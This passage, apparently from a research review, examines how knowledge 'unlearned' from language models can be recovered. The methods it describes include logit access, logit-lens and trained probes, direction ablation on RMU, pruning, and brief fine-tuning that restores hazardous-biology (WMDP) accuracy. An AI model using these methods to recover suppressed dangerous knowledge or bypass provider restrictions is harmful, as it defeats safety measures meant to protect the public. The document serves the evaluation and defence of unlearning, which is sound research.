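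Unlearning can also leave facts too probable. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, models that passed a common comparison with a retrained model still had a loss 2.82 lower than a never-taught model on new phrasings of the forgotten facts. Kaleem cites this as another case of facts becoming too improbable, but loss is the negative of log-probability, so these facts were about 17 times more probable than they should have been. Both results can be true if unlearning makes an answer much less likely in the wordings used for training but leaves it too likely in others.

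A model can also pass a probability test while still holding the facts. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* subtracted 10 from the logits of the answers meant to be forgotten and changed nothing else. That was enough to pass every output-based test in 12 of 45 combinations of model and random seed. A developer who knew the test could make the same change.

### Multiple-choice scores already use this access

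A common way of scoring benchmarks requires access to the model's probabilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The code released with it runs the evaluation with a program called the Language Model Evaluation Harness, according to a copy of the code's instructions on Ecosyste.ms. The program's standard multiple-choice protocol, which *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) also follows, compares the log-probabilities of the options and counts the highest as the model's choice, without asking the model to write an answer.

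A model can therefore score well on questions it would refuse to answer in text. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) scores WMDP's cybersecurity questions by the model's first output logits, even when the model's written answer would have begun with "The answer is". A method can also lower the score without removing much knowledge, because it only has to disturb the ranking of a few tokens at one position, as *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) points out. So a paper that reports WMDP results under "black-box" access may have assumed an attacker who sees logits. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* had to score the written text for closed models whose logits were unavailable.

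### Hidden knowledge or a changed format

Comparing the two kinds of scoring is one way to investigate a problem in Doshi and Stickland's experiments, where a model's score rose mainly because it began choosing an option at all. If an unlearned model knows the answer but no longer writes "A", "B", "C" or "D", the logits of those four letters should reveal it.

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on WMDP's biology questions, with eight unlearning methods and three families of models. They rewrote the questions as poems or conversations, translated them, removed technical terms, or put irrelevant text before them. They then scored each answer twice, once by the token the model wrote and once by the highest logit among the four answer letters. When the model wrote something other than one of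 those letters, they gave the answer a text score of 25%, the expected result of guessing.

The original model scored 66.5%, and RMU reduced this to about 30%. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers were in the right format, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues take this as some support for the idea that unlearning suppresses the output and leaves the knowledge in place. But they also found that text and logit scores agreed closely across models, which counts against that idea. If the RMU model's logit score was also about 30%, then on the questions it answered in the wrong format, its logits must have favored the correct answer only about 23% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The well-formatted answers may be to questions that RMU affected less.

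The results for another method, ELM, show the limits of this test. About 90% of its answers had the right format, but accuracy was only about 30%, so formatting didn't explain the low score. Putting Hindi text before the question raised accuracy to 57.3%, measured by logits as well as by text. The model had evidently kept much of the knowledge, although this didn't show in its logits when the question was asked without the Hindi text. Jang and colleagues' comparison can therefore detect an answer hidden by a change of format, but low logits for the correct answer on one prompt don't establish that the knowledge is gone.

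### From labels to full probabilities

Membership inference on removed records provides further evidence of how much probabilities help an attacker. In *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack with three levels of access. Despite the title, this experiment used image classifiers, and the attacker could query the model both before and after removal. The table gives the attack's accuracy; guessing would score 50%.

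| What the attacker sees | Chest X-rays | Faces (CelebA) | Objects (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label only | 50.2% | 52.8% | 50.2% |
| Top few probabilities | 56.3% | 62.8% | 60.5% |
| All probabilities | 56.7% | 66.3% | 60.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the first few probabilities. On X-rays and objects, the rest added less than half a percentage point, well within the variation between runs.

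The label still reveals much more than this attack extracts. Another attack in the same benchmark, given only labels, reached 81.3% on X-rays and 93.7% on objects. It used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change the model's prediction. An attacker who sees all the probabilities can run that attack too, so more access never makes the best available attack worse. But a weak attack with full probabilities may do worse than a strong one with only labels, and a tester who tries only the weak one will then underestimate the risk.

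### Whether hiding probabilities protects the answer

An attacker who can't see the probabilities can still find a moderately likely answer by sampling, though it takes more effort. Many of the leaks that Reisizadeh and colleagues found appeared within 128 samples, so an attacker would hardly need the probabilities to find those. If an answer appears about once in 10,000 samples, the effort may deter someone who wants one phone number but not someone who wants a dangerous recipe.

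If a service hides the probabilities, an attacker who can only sample will almost never see an answer with a probability of 1 in 200 trillion. Hiding them also stops the attacker from looking for the least probable postcode, but only if the service removes the bias control too. Otherwise, the attacker can still compare tokens by finding how much bias each needs to become the model's first choice. Carlini and colleagues estimate that having both log-probabilities and a bias control saves an attacker about a factor of ten. They suggest that services forbid using both in one query, replace the bias control with a list of banned tokens, or add noise to the logits, though each of these would make the service less useful to legitimate users.

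Partial restrictions have left other routes to the probabilities open. According to *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), OpenAI had by March 2024 stopped the bias control from changing which tokens appeared in the list of top log-probabilities. This closed the most efficient route, but the slower search that Nazir and colleagues described a year later needs only the top token's log-probability and a bias that can change the model's choice. A service also cannot take back probabilities that a user saved from an older version of the model, which *TRACE* uses to reconstruct removed text.

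## Reading the hidden states

The probabilities that a service reports come from the model's last hidden state. An attacker with activation access can read the hidden states at every layer while the model runs, but can't change them or the weights. Few people have exactly this access, because anyone who downloads a model can also alter it, and a chatbot's users see no hidden states. An auditor might have it if a developer let them observe a model without giving them a copy. Most of the evidence on this kind of attack comes from researchers who had the weights but used them only to run the model and read its hidden states.

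### The logit lens

The logit lens, a technique from interpretability research, turns a hidden state into a ranking of tokens. It takes the multiplication that normally produces the logits from the last layer's state and applies it to earlier layers:

1. The attacker runs the model on a question and saves the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ that each layer $\ell$ computes at the last token.
2. The attacker rescales each state with the model's final normalisation, written $\phi$, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary.
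3. The softmax formula turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$D^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\phi(h^{(\ell)})\right).$$

Applying the unembedding matrix to the hidden states gives one list of probabilities per layer, roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. This works because each layer refines the state it receives, so the token the model finally predicts often appears several layers early. The unembedding matrix is part of the weights, so an auditor who sees only hidden states would have to get it from the developer or train their own decoder.

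### Two ways to collect candidates

Patil and colleagues built two attacks that use the logit lens. Suppose a developer has edited a model to forget that Ana Ruiz was born in Lima. The probability the lens assigns to "Lima" is 1% at layer 16, 30% at layer 17, and almost zero by the last layer.

The head projection attack pools the $k$ most probable tokens from each of several layers. With four tokens from each of five layers, the attacker has up to 20 candidates, including "Lima". The probability delta attack instead subtracts each layer's probabilities from the next layer's, $D^{(\ell+1)} - D^{(\ell)}$, and keeps the tokens that rose or fell the most. This can find an answer whose probability changes sharply between two layers, even if it never ranks near the top in any layer.

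The 2023 experiments used an open model called GPT-J and an editing method called ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one layer. The facts came from the CounterFact dataset, and each had a one-token answer that GPT-J gave correctly before the edit. For comparison, a text-only attack prompted the edited model with paraphrases of the question and sampled its replies. After an ordinary edit, which trained the model to give an empty reply, 20 candidates from the hidden states included the deleted answer 38% of the time, while the text-only attack found it 29% of the time. A single guess from the probability delta attack was right for 18% of the facts.

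Patil and colleagues then tried other training objectives as defences. The table gives the share of deleted facts that each attack recovered with 20 candidates.

| What the edit trains the model to do | Head projection | Probability delta | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give an empty reply | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Make the answer less probable | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Give a false answer | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% |
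| Keep the answer out of each layer's top tokens | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| Make all tokens equally probable at each layer (maximum entropy) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |
| Forget paraphrases of the question too | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% |

The maximum-entropy defence cut recovery from the hidden states to about 2%, but recovery by rephrasing, which any chatbot user could try without access to the model's internals, remained at about 28%. Teaching the model a false answer instead gave the best protection against rephrasing but almost none against the logit lens.

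The likely reason is that the defence flattened the probabilities only for the wording used in the edit, and a paraphrase produces different hidden states. An attacker with activation access can also rephrase the question, so they recover at least 27.9% of these facts rather than 2.4%. They could also apply the logit lens to the paraphrases, which the 2.4% figure doesn't cover. Training on paraphrases didn't help much, because it protected against those exact paraphrases but failed on new ones.

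These rates lack a baseline for guessing, so some may overstate what the model kept. The maximum-entropy figure may understate it, since a model without the fact would still rank countries above other words when asked for a country, while a flattened list doesn't.

The defence was also weaker with MEMIT, an editing method that changes several layers. Attacks then recovered 34% to 39% of the CounterFact facts from the hidden states and 51% by rephrasing. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (Patil, Sung and colleagues, 2025) later studied a model that takes images as well as text. Under the maximum-entropy defence, head projection recovered 18.5% and rephrasing both image and question recovered 43.1%. Keeping the answer out of the top tokens worked much better in that study, with recovery rates of 3.6% and 15.7% respectively. A defence aimed at the hidden states can therefore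 help against rephrasing too, but testers have to check whether it does.

### A theorem about what the output hides

*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, published in September 2026 by Reisizadeh and three colleagues, explains mathematically how a model could retain an answer without showing it in its output. The explanation relies on the fact that adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities softmax produces, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. If moving the hidden state in some direction $v$ raises all the logits equally, then anything the model encodes along $v$ doesn't affect the text.

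Let $S$ be the sensitive answer, $R$ the last hidden state, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the context, meaning the prompt and the answer so far. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem gives two bounds:

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S).$$

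The average position of the hidden state along $v$ for a given answer is $\mu_S$, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise around that position. $N$ is the entropy power, which equals the variance for a normal distribution. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how far the direction is from perfectly blind.

Suppose the secret is a patient's blood-sugar level, $\mu_S$ has a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1, and $\tau^2$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.01. The hidden state then carries at least 3.3 bits of information about the level, enough to identify one of ten equally likely values, while the output carries less than 0.0002 bits. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that suppressing an answer in the output doesn't erase it from the hidden states.

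The comparison is uneven, however, because only the output bound is conditioned on $C$. It counts only what the output adds for someone who already knows the prompt, while the hidden-state bound also counts the great deal that the hidden state reveals about the prompt itself. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different hidden states, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all the conditions of the proof. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) had similarly concluded that a representation contains as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence.

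The hidden states of a model that was never trained on medical records still identify the patient named in the prompt, and someone with the hospital's files could use that to look up the patient's level. The mutual information between the hidden states and the level is therefore high, even though the model has learned nothing about the level.

The output bound has the reverse problem, because $I(S;Z \mid C)$ is zero for every model, including an original model that answers every question correctly. In the theorem's setup, the context $C$ fully determines the hidden state, and the next token depends only on that state and on chance. Once $C$ is known, neither the token nor the hidden state can add information about the right answer. The proof avoids this only by assuming that the hidden state contains noise independent of the context, which conflicts with the setup.

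The theorem can't be used to distinguish a model that contains a hidden answer from one that never had it. A model could still encode an answer in blind directions, which its own decoder doesn't pick up, but only experiments can show whether unlearned models do this.

### A trained decoder for every layer

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* uses probes, small models trained to read information from another model's hidden states. Earlier work on hazardous knowledge mostly used probes that chose among multiple-choice options. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead trained a generative probe, which writes out an answer token by token. For each layer, they trained a copy of the unlearned model's final decoder on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the other 20%, leaving the unlearned model itself unchanged.

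On TOFU, for almost every unlearning method, the probes recovered more from the hidden states than the models' output revealed. On the news articles in MUSE, models unlearned with several of the methods reproduced almost no text word for word, but the probes still recovered substantial passages from several layers. One test question asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist retraining, answered 2004, 2000 and 2001 respectively. The probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005, for all three.

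The WMDP result depends heavily on the type of probe. Reisizadeh and colleagues rewrote the biology questions as open-ended ones and had a language model grade the answers. RMU had looked best on multiple choice and had resisted simpler probes, but the generative probe extracted more from it than from NPO or SimNPO. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO scored almost zero on their written answers, yet the probes extracted substantial hazardous content from them too.

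### Whether the probe supplies the answer

The main objection to these results is that a probe can learn the answers during training. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that, in terms of information, finding a property in a representation is no different from learning the task. The hidden state might encode only who the question is about, and the probe might supply an answer it learned in training.

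A probe tested on held-out questions can't have memorised their answers, but training on related questions can still help it. The TOFU forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors. If the split was by question, as the description suggests, the probe trained on about 16 of each author's 20 questions. It could learn an author's nationality and genre from those and use them to predict some of the other answers. Keeping all the questions about certain authors out of the training set would prevent this.

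The probe also learns the benchmark's style of answer, which the unlearned model has no chance to learn, and this may account for part of the gap between hidden states and output. Training the same probe on a model that never saw the forget set would control for this, but the reported results don't include that control. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a suitable measure, the usable information a representation provides beyond a baseline, which here would be the hidden states of the model that never saw the forget set.

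A second objection is that a probe may find traces nobody could use. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that processing can't add information but can make it more useful to someone with limited data. An outsider is unlikely to have 320 of the 400 forgotten answers to train a probe on, though an auditor or developer would. The logit lens doesn't need any answers. Some traces are clearly usable, since *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) restored over half of the lost performance on English questions by altering hidden states.

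Evidence also comes from an experiment that doesn't use a trained probe. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) copied a hidden state from a model trained on the TOFU authors into one that wasn't. On its own, the second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly. With a state from a late enough layer, it predicted all of them, so the missing information must have come from the copied state. The layer at which the answer was complete varied widely between questions, which gives an attacker good reason to search many layers. But because the state came from the original model, the experiment shows only that hidden states can contain a readable answer, not that they still do after unlearning.

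### A comparison with a never-taught model

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tested unlearned models and used a never-taught model as the control. They copied a hidden state from the unlearned model into the original model, which knows the facts and can decode them. They then measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. If the state still contained the fact, it would hardly fall. If unlearning had erased the fact, it would fall as far as it did with a state from the never-taught model. For question $i$ and layer $\ell$, the share erased is

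$$E_{i,\ell} = \frac{\Delta^{\text{unlearned}}_{i,\ell}}{\Delta^{\text{never taught}}_{i,\ell}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the fall and values outside the range from 0 to 1 count as 0 or 1. A weighted average over layers gives a score of 0 for intact knowledge and 1 for knowledge as absent as in the never-taught model. As a check, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained without half of the forget set scored 0.50.

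The score separated 30 models that had learned the forget set from 30 that hadn't. Given one model of each kind, it would rank them correctly 97% of the time. The logit lens, compared with the same never-taught model, would do so 93% of the time. Reading hidden states can therefore detect leftover knowledge quite reliably when the tester has a proper control.

The logit lens can still miss knowledge. In one test, a model trained to unlearn facts by saying it didn't know was asked for an author's genre, historical fiction. The logit lens indicated that 80% of the fact was gone, but copying the hidden states into the original model indicated only 21%. Lee, Kim and Jo attribute the difference to a shift in how the unlearned model represented the fact, which the original model's remaining layers could decode but the final multiplication alone could not.

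The amount erased also varied by method. In each method's best configuration, training on "I don't know" replies scored 0.25, NPO 0.62, SimNPO 0.74, and AltPO, which trains on plausible alternative answers, 0.82. The cut-off that best separated models with the knowledge from those without it was 0.77. These tests used the same TOFU forget set and small Llama model as *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, though the unlearning settings may have differed. The results support that paper's claim that NPO and SimNPO leave knowledge behind, but suggest that both also remove a good deal. The test needs the original model and a retrained one to set the scale, so it suits developers and auditors better than outside attackers.

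### Training against the probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, PARS, that tries to make the hidden states unreadable. It alternates between two steps. Probes at several layers learn to extract the forget set, and then the model's weights change so that those probes do worse. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\phi^*(\theta)$ for the best probes against it, the objective is

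$$\min_{\theta}\left[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))\right].$$

The first term is the NPO objective, and the second preserves performance on the retain set. The third rewards the model when the probes at the chosen layers $L_p$ make large errors.

On TOFU, PARS reduced the share of forgotten questions answered correctly to 13.0%, compared with 26.7% for the original model and 15.6% for SimNPO, the next best method. Sampling 64 answers per question still exposed 73.7% of the facts, compared with 84.3% for the original model. Part of that 73.7% is due to guessing, as was the case for the retrained model in *Leak@k*.

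PARS resisted brief retraining on the news articles better than SAM. Its score for word-for-word recall afterwards was 26.8, compared with 41.3 for SAM. That is a reduction of 35%, although the figure given in the paper's text is 61%.

The effect of PARS on hidden states is harder to judge. For the stag-party question, the probe at layer 28 produced nonsense instead of 2005. But layer 28 is one of the four layers at which PARS was trained against probes on that benchmark, so the example only shows that it resists an attack used in its training. The maximum-entropy defence also did well against the attack it was designed for, but rephrasing still worked against it. A better test would use a different kind of probe, at other layers and with new wordings.

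PARS may also have created a new weakness. It scored −104.6 on a membership-inference measure based on token probabilities, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods. A score this extreme suggests over-unlearning, which could let an attacker who sees token probabilities identify what the developer removed, although Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better forgetting.

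### The geometry of known subjects

A study from November 2026 looks for suppressed knowledge without decoding any answers. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, start from the idea that questions about a familiar subject should push the hidden states in a common direction, while questions about an unknown one should push them in many. Their method has four steps:

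1. They feed the model a question together with its correct answer and average the hidden states over all the tokens.
2. They do the same with the names replaced, so that "Harry Potter" becomes "Alex Ryden".
3. They subtract the second average from the first, which should cancel the effect of grammar and leave the effect of the subject.
4. They divide the differences into ten batches, find each batch's average direction and measure how far apart the ten directions are.

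The scatter of the ten directions is 0 if they all agree and about 2 if they are at right angles to one another. In Llama-2-7B, the scatter was 0.80 for Harry Potter and 1.54 for TOFU's invented authors, whom the model had never encountered. Harry Potter had the lower scatter in all ten models tested, though in one the values were close, at 1.12 and 1.15.

This may not measure knowledge, however. The TOFU directions might scatter simply because the questions cover many authors, each with a different replacement, while the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world and many involve the same change of name. A further comparison with Star Wars has the same problem, since that is also a single world. A fairer test would compare a hundred questions about one invented author with a hundred about one real author.

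Peleg and colleagues also applied five unlearning methods to three models and checked whether scatter predicted how well attacks recovered the knowledge. One attack, which put five solved questions about the subject into the prompt, recovered less from models with more scatter (rank correlation −0.51). For adversarial suffixes and attacks that alter hidden states, related measures of spread correlated positively with recovery (+0.45 and +0.48). Only the result for solved questions was both statistically significant and stable when they left out one run at a time, and that attack had little effect on average.

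After gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, the model's answers no longer overlapped with the forgotten ones at all, but the scatter hardly changed. Peleg and colleagues take this as a sign of suppressed knowledge, though it could equally mean that the questions were still about a single subject. More scatter also went with less recovery by one attack but more by others, so an auditor couldn't choose a safe level of scatter and would still have to run the attacks.

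## Changing the model's activations or weights

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested a model unlearned with RMU on WMDP's biology questions. Using the logit lens, they got at most 31.8% of the answers right, little better than guessing. When they altered the model's hidden states while it ran, its accuracy rose to 64.7%, about the same as the original model's 64.4%. They hadn't changed the weights, so most of the knowledge must still have been in them.

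An attacker needs access to a model's weights to alter its hidden states. Beyond that access, some attacks use the original model or part of the forget set, while others need only a few samples of harmless text.

### Altering the hidden states

RMU scrambles the hidden states in a regular way. In each layer it pushes them in much the same direction, which an attacker can find and cancel:

1. The attacker runs hazardous questions through the original and the unlearned model and saves the output of every layer.
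2. For each layer, the attacker subtracts the original model's average output from the unlearned model's and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction $r$.
3. While the unlearned model answers a new question, the attacker removes the part of each hidden state $h$ that lies along $r$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r.$$

In this form the attack needs the original model, so it belongs under two-checkpoint access. Łucki and colleagues suggest two ways to do without the original. The attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model until the knowledge returns and use that version instead, or can compare the unlearned model's hidden states on hazardous and harmless text. The attack was less effective against NPO, where accuracy rose from 29.5% to 45.1%. NPO may have removed more of the knowledge, or may hide it less regularly.

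### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. Łucki and colleagues looked for weights that affected the results on hazardous text but not on general questions. In the RMU model, these were 0.9% of the weights, and pruning them raised accuracy from 29.9% to 54.0%. Pruning is unlikely to add knowledge of biology, so those weights were probably suppressing knowledge the model still had.

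Fine-tuning worked even better. Łucki and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Thirty training steps on ten samples from the retain set brought the RMU model back to 61.6% and the NPO model to 52.7%. A thousand samples fully restored the original performance. Five samples from the forget set brought the RMU model to 62.4%.

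The ten samples that Łucki and colleagues call unrelated were, for the RMU model, harmless biology, which is still fairly close to the removed subject. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used more distant tasks, such as maths problems. They compared 12 unlearning methods and found that fine-tuning on text from the forget set weakened the unlearning more than these tasks did. NPO held up better than RMU against related text, but RMU held up better on multiple-choice questions after training on the unrelated tasks. Tests in the benchmark paper *BLUR* (2025) also showed more recovery from more relevant text, though even lorem ipsum, a mock-Latin filler text, improved the answers slightly.

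An attacker can find relevant text without having the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked up public articles on the topics of 15 WMDP questions and had GPT write paragraphs of general background. They made sure none of this text directly answered a test question. A language model then graded free-form answers to 70 hazardous questions on a ten-point scale. The original model averaged 5.92, while the model unlearned with NPO scored 1 before fine-tuning on this text and 5.08 after.

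In another test, Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn facts about TOFU authors, then fine-tuned the model on text that left out one book by each author. After light unlearning, the attack recovered more than 70% of the omitted titles. It recovered fewer after more unlearning or too much fine-tuning.

Newer methods have much the same weakness. None of those tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), including the one it proposes, withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), even fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can undo unlearning.

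### Eleven attacks on 65 models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues attacked 65 models in 11 ways. They made 64 of the models by using eight methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saving eight versions during each run. The other was a publicly released model.

Five of the attacks change only the prompt. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to choose tokens that make the right answer more likely, and BEAST chooses tokens by their probability. In PAIR, a second language model writes and revises the added text. The fifth attack uses a hand-written header that presents the questions as a verified answer key.

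The other six attacks tamper with the model. One adds a trained perturbation to the token embeddings, and another adds one to the hidden states at layer 5. A third prunes the 15% of weights that matter least. The remaining three fine-tune the model. One uses LoRA on Wikipedia text, one uses LoRA on biology papers, and one trains all the weights on biology papers.

The table shows what the attacks needed. A forward pass runs the model once, and a backward pass computes how its weights or inputs should change. Each fine-tuning step takes one of each.

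| Attack | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt search with gradients | 64 biology questions | 2,560 to 25,600 forward passes, 10 to 50 backward |
| Perturbing embeddings or hidden states | 64 biology questions | 600 forward passes, 600 backward |
| Pruning | 64 biology questions | 224 forward passes |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | 400 Wikipedia samples | 50 steps |
| Fine-tuning on related text | 64 or 400 samples from biology papers | 1 to 50 steps |

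Fine-tuning therefore took far less compute than searching for a prompt. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps were enough to recover more than 30 percentage points of accuracy for every method that had kept the model useful. They say that all their fine-tuning stayed within 16 steps, but four of the nine settings they list ran for 25 to 50, so some of the best results may come from longer runs. Even so, a single step on 64 samples of harmless biology text raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

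The next table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the original model and three of the methods. ELM trains a model to answer as if it knew little about the subject. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during unlearning and trains the model to resist them. The last column gives the score, from 0 to 1, on MT-Bench, a test of long written answers.

| Model | Before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Written answers |
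|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Judged by prompts alone, RMU looks slightly safer than ELM, and both look fairly successful. Tampering brought ELM all the way back to the original model's level. Only TAR resisted, and it could barely write a fluent answer. Che and colleagues combine removal and damage in a single score. If $W$ is accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, $U$ is a weighted average of three general tests, $M$ is the original model and $M'$ the unlearned one, then

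$$S = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - 0.25}.$$

A score of 1 means the model can only guess on the removed subject and has lost no ability on other subjects. TAR lowered $W$ by 0.42 but also lowered $U$ by 0.38, so it scored only 0.09. ELM scored 0.95.

Che and colleagues consider TAR's resistance unremarkable because the model is so badly damaged. Fan and colleagues also found that TAR was much worse than RMU at tasks that require written answers. But damage alone doesn't explain the resistance. Gradient ascent with a retain term damaged the model about as much, scoring 0.13 on written answers and close to TAR on the other general tests, yet tampering raised its WMDP accuracy from 0.25 to 0.67. TAR's training against simulated attacks therefore seems to have added some resistance, but with more damage than any developer would accept.

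### How far more access helps

Because the access levels nest, an attacker with more access can still run every weaker attack. Let $A_L$ be the set of all attacks possible at access level $L$ with a given budget, and let $R_a$ again be the share of the removed knowledge that attack $a$ recovers. If level $L'$ includes everything that level $L$ allows, then $A_L \subseteq A_{L'}$, and so

$$\sup_{a \in A_L} R_a \le \sup_{a \in A_{L'}} R_a.$$

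More access can therefore never lower the best possible result, but it can lower the measured one, because testers try only a finite list of attacks, which may include a good prompt but no equally good way of tampering. This happened with the original model in the table above, where the best input attack reached 0.75 and the best tampering attack 0.71, even though anyone who could tamper with the model could also have used the winning prompt.

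Che and colleagues compared the better result from two kinds of fine-tuning, LoRA and full, with the best of five input attacks. Fine-tuning did as well or better on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied its own input attack, which it had kept secret from the defending researchers. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

The comparison is harder on fine-tuning than it may appear, because two of the attacks it was compared with, GCG and AutoPrompt, also require the model's weights. They use gradients to search for a prompt, although anyone can send the finished prompt. Fine-tuning beat or matched even these attacks on nearly every model, so it must have done at least as well against the ones that need no gradients.

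This makes fine-tuning a reasonable, cautious way to estimate what unknown prompts might extract, but it doesn't set an upper limit. All 65 models descend from one Llama model, and 64 of them are successive versions from eight unlearning runs, so they are far from independent trials. The estimate may also not carry over to a different test, because success on WMDP only weakly predicted how the models did on the Institute's separate evaluation of biological capabilities.

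Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service, where customers supply training data but never receive the weights. Hu and colleagues include these customers among their possible attackers. Their access doesn't fit on the ladder of access levels, because they can change the weights but can't read the hidden states. They may also face a defence that someone holding the weights does not. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* found that a provider could restore some of the unlearning by applying the same update again after each customer's fine-tuning.

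### What to report

Because attackers keep their weaker options, the figure for an access level should be the highest result from any tested attack that needs that level or less. If $T$ is the set of attacks tested and $\ell(a)$ is the access that attack $a$ needs, the result to report for level $L$ is

$$\hat{R}_L = \max\{R_a : a \in T,\ \ell(a) \le L\}.$$

By this rule, the original model's accuracy under weight access is 0.75, even though tampering reached only 0.71. For the maximum-entropy defence under activation access, the figure is 27.9%, which came from rephrasing.

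The access an attack requires includes the access needed to find it. If a gradient search found the prompt behind RMU's 0.34 under the best input attack, the attack required access to gradients as well as text input. Text access would be enough if a prompt found on another open model also worked on this one, but the tester would have to check that it does.

The maximum also depends on how thoroughly the tester searches for effective attack settings. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) describes a system that searches for the best settings for each pairing of attack and model. Across 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, most of the models' built-in defences failed under this search. A defence that passes a test at a single learning rate may have passed only because the attack's settings were badly chosen.

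Trying many settings creates a smaller problem, since the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. A tester can reduce this bias by using half the questions to choose the best attack and reporting its score on the other half.

A small rise in accuracy after an attack may mean that the unlearning worked, but it may also mean that the model collapsed or that the method never suppressed anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tries to tell these cases apart by measuring how much unlearning changed the model's internal structure, both for the removed subject and in general. Models that had hardly changed gained almost nothing from fine-tuning, whereas RMU, which had changed mainly on the removed subject, regained 27 percentage points. Reports should therefore give accuracy before and after the attack, along with a measure of general ability, because a method that did nothing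 can look robust if only the rise is reported.

### Remembering and being taught

Feng and colleagues object that fine-tuning can teach a model the facts that the tester then credits it with remembering. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy on other questions from the set rose significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it had no memory of these authors to recover. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would have taken it for leftover knowledge.

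Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to accidental patterns in TOFU, which let a model guess facts about one author from facts about others. There may also be a simpler explanation. Their set has ten questions about each author, so some training questions may have given away answers to test questions, unless each author's questions were all placed in either the training set or the test set. Under both explanations, the gain came from the attack.

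The question format can also inflate how much knowledge fine-tuning appears to recover. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuned unlearned models regained the original model's accuracy on WMDP when scored on the letters A to D, but recovered much less fully when scored on the probability of each option's full text, particularly with NPO. Some of what fine-tuning restores may therefore be the ability to pick a letter. This weakens the results from Łucki and colleagues, who scored letters, more than those from Hu and colleagues, who graded written answers.

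The objection also applies to prompt attacks. Łucki and colleagues' strongest prompt attack adds a 100-token prefix to each question, and Feng and colleagues calculate that such a prefix can hold about 1,500 bits. That is roughly enough to encode the answers to 55% of WMDP's biology questions, which is about the accuracy the attack reached. But this only shows what a prefix could hold. Łucki and colleagues optimised theirs on six questions, which contain very little information about the other answers.

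Feng and colleagues conclude that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible, a principle they call minimal information injection. They want testers to disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack may add.

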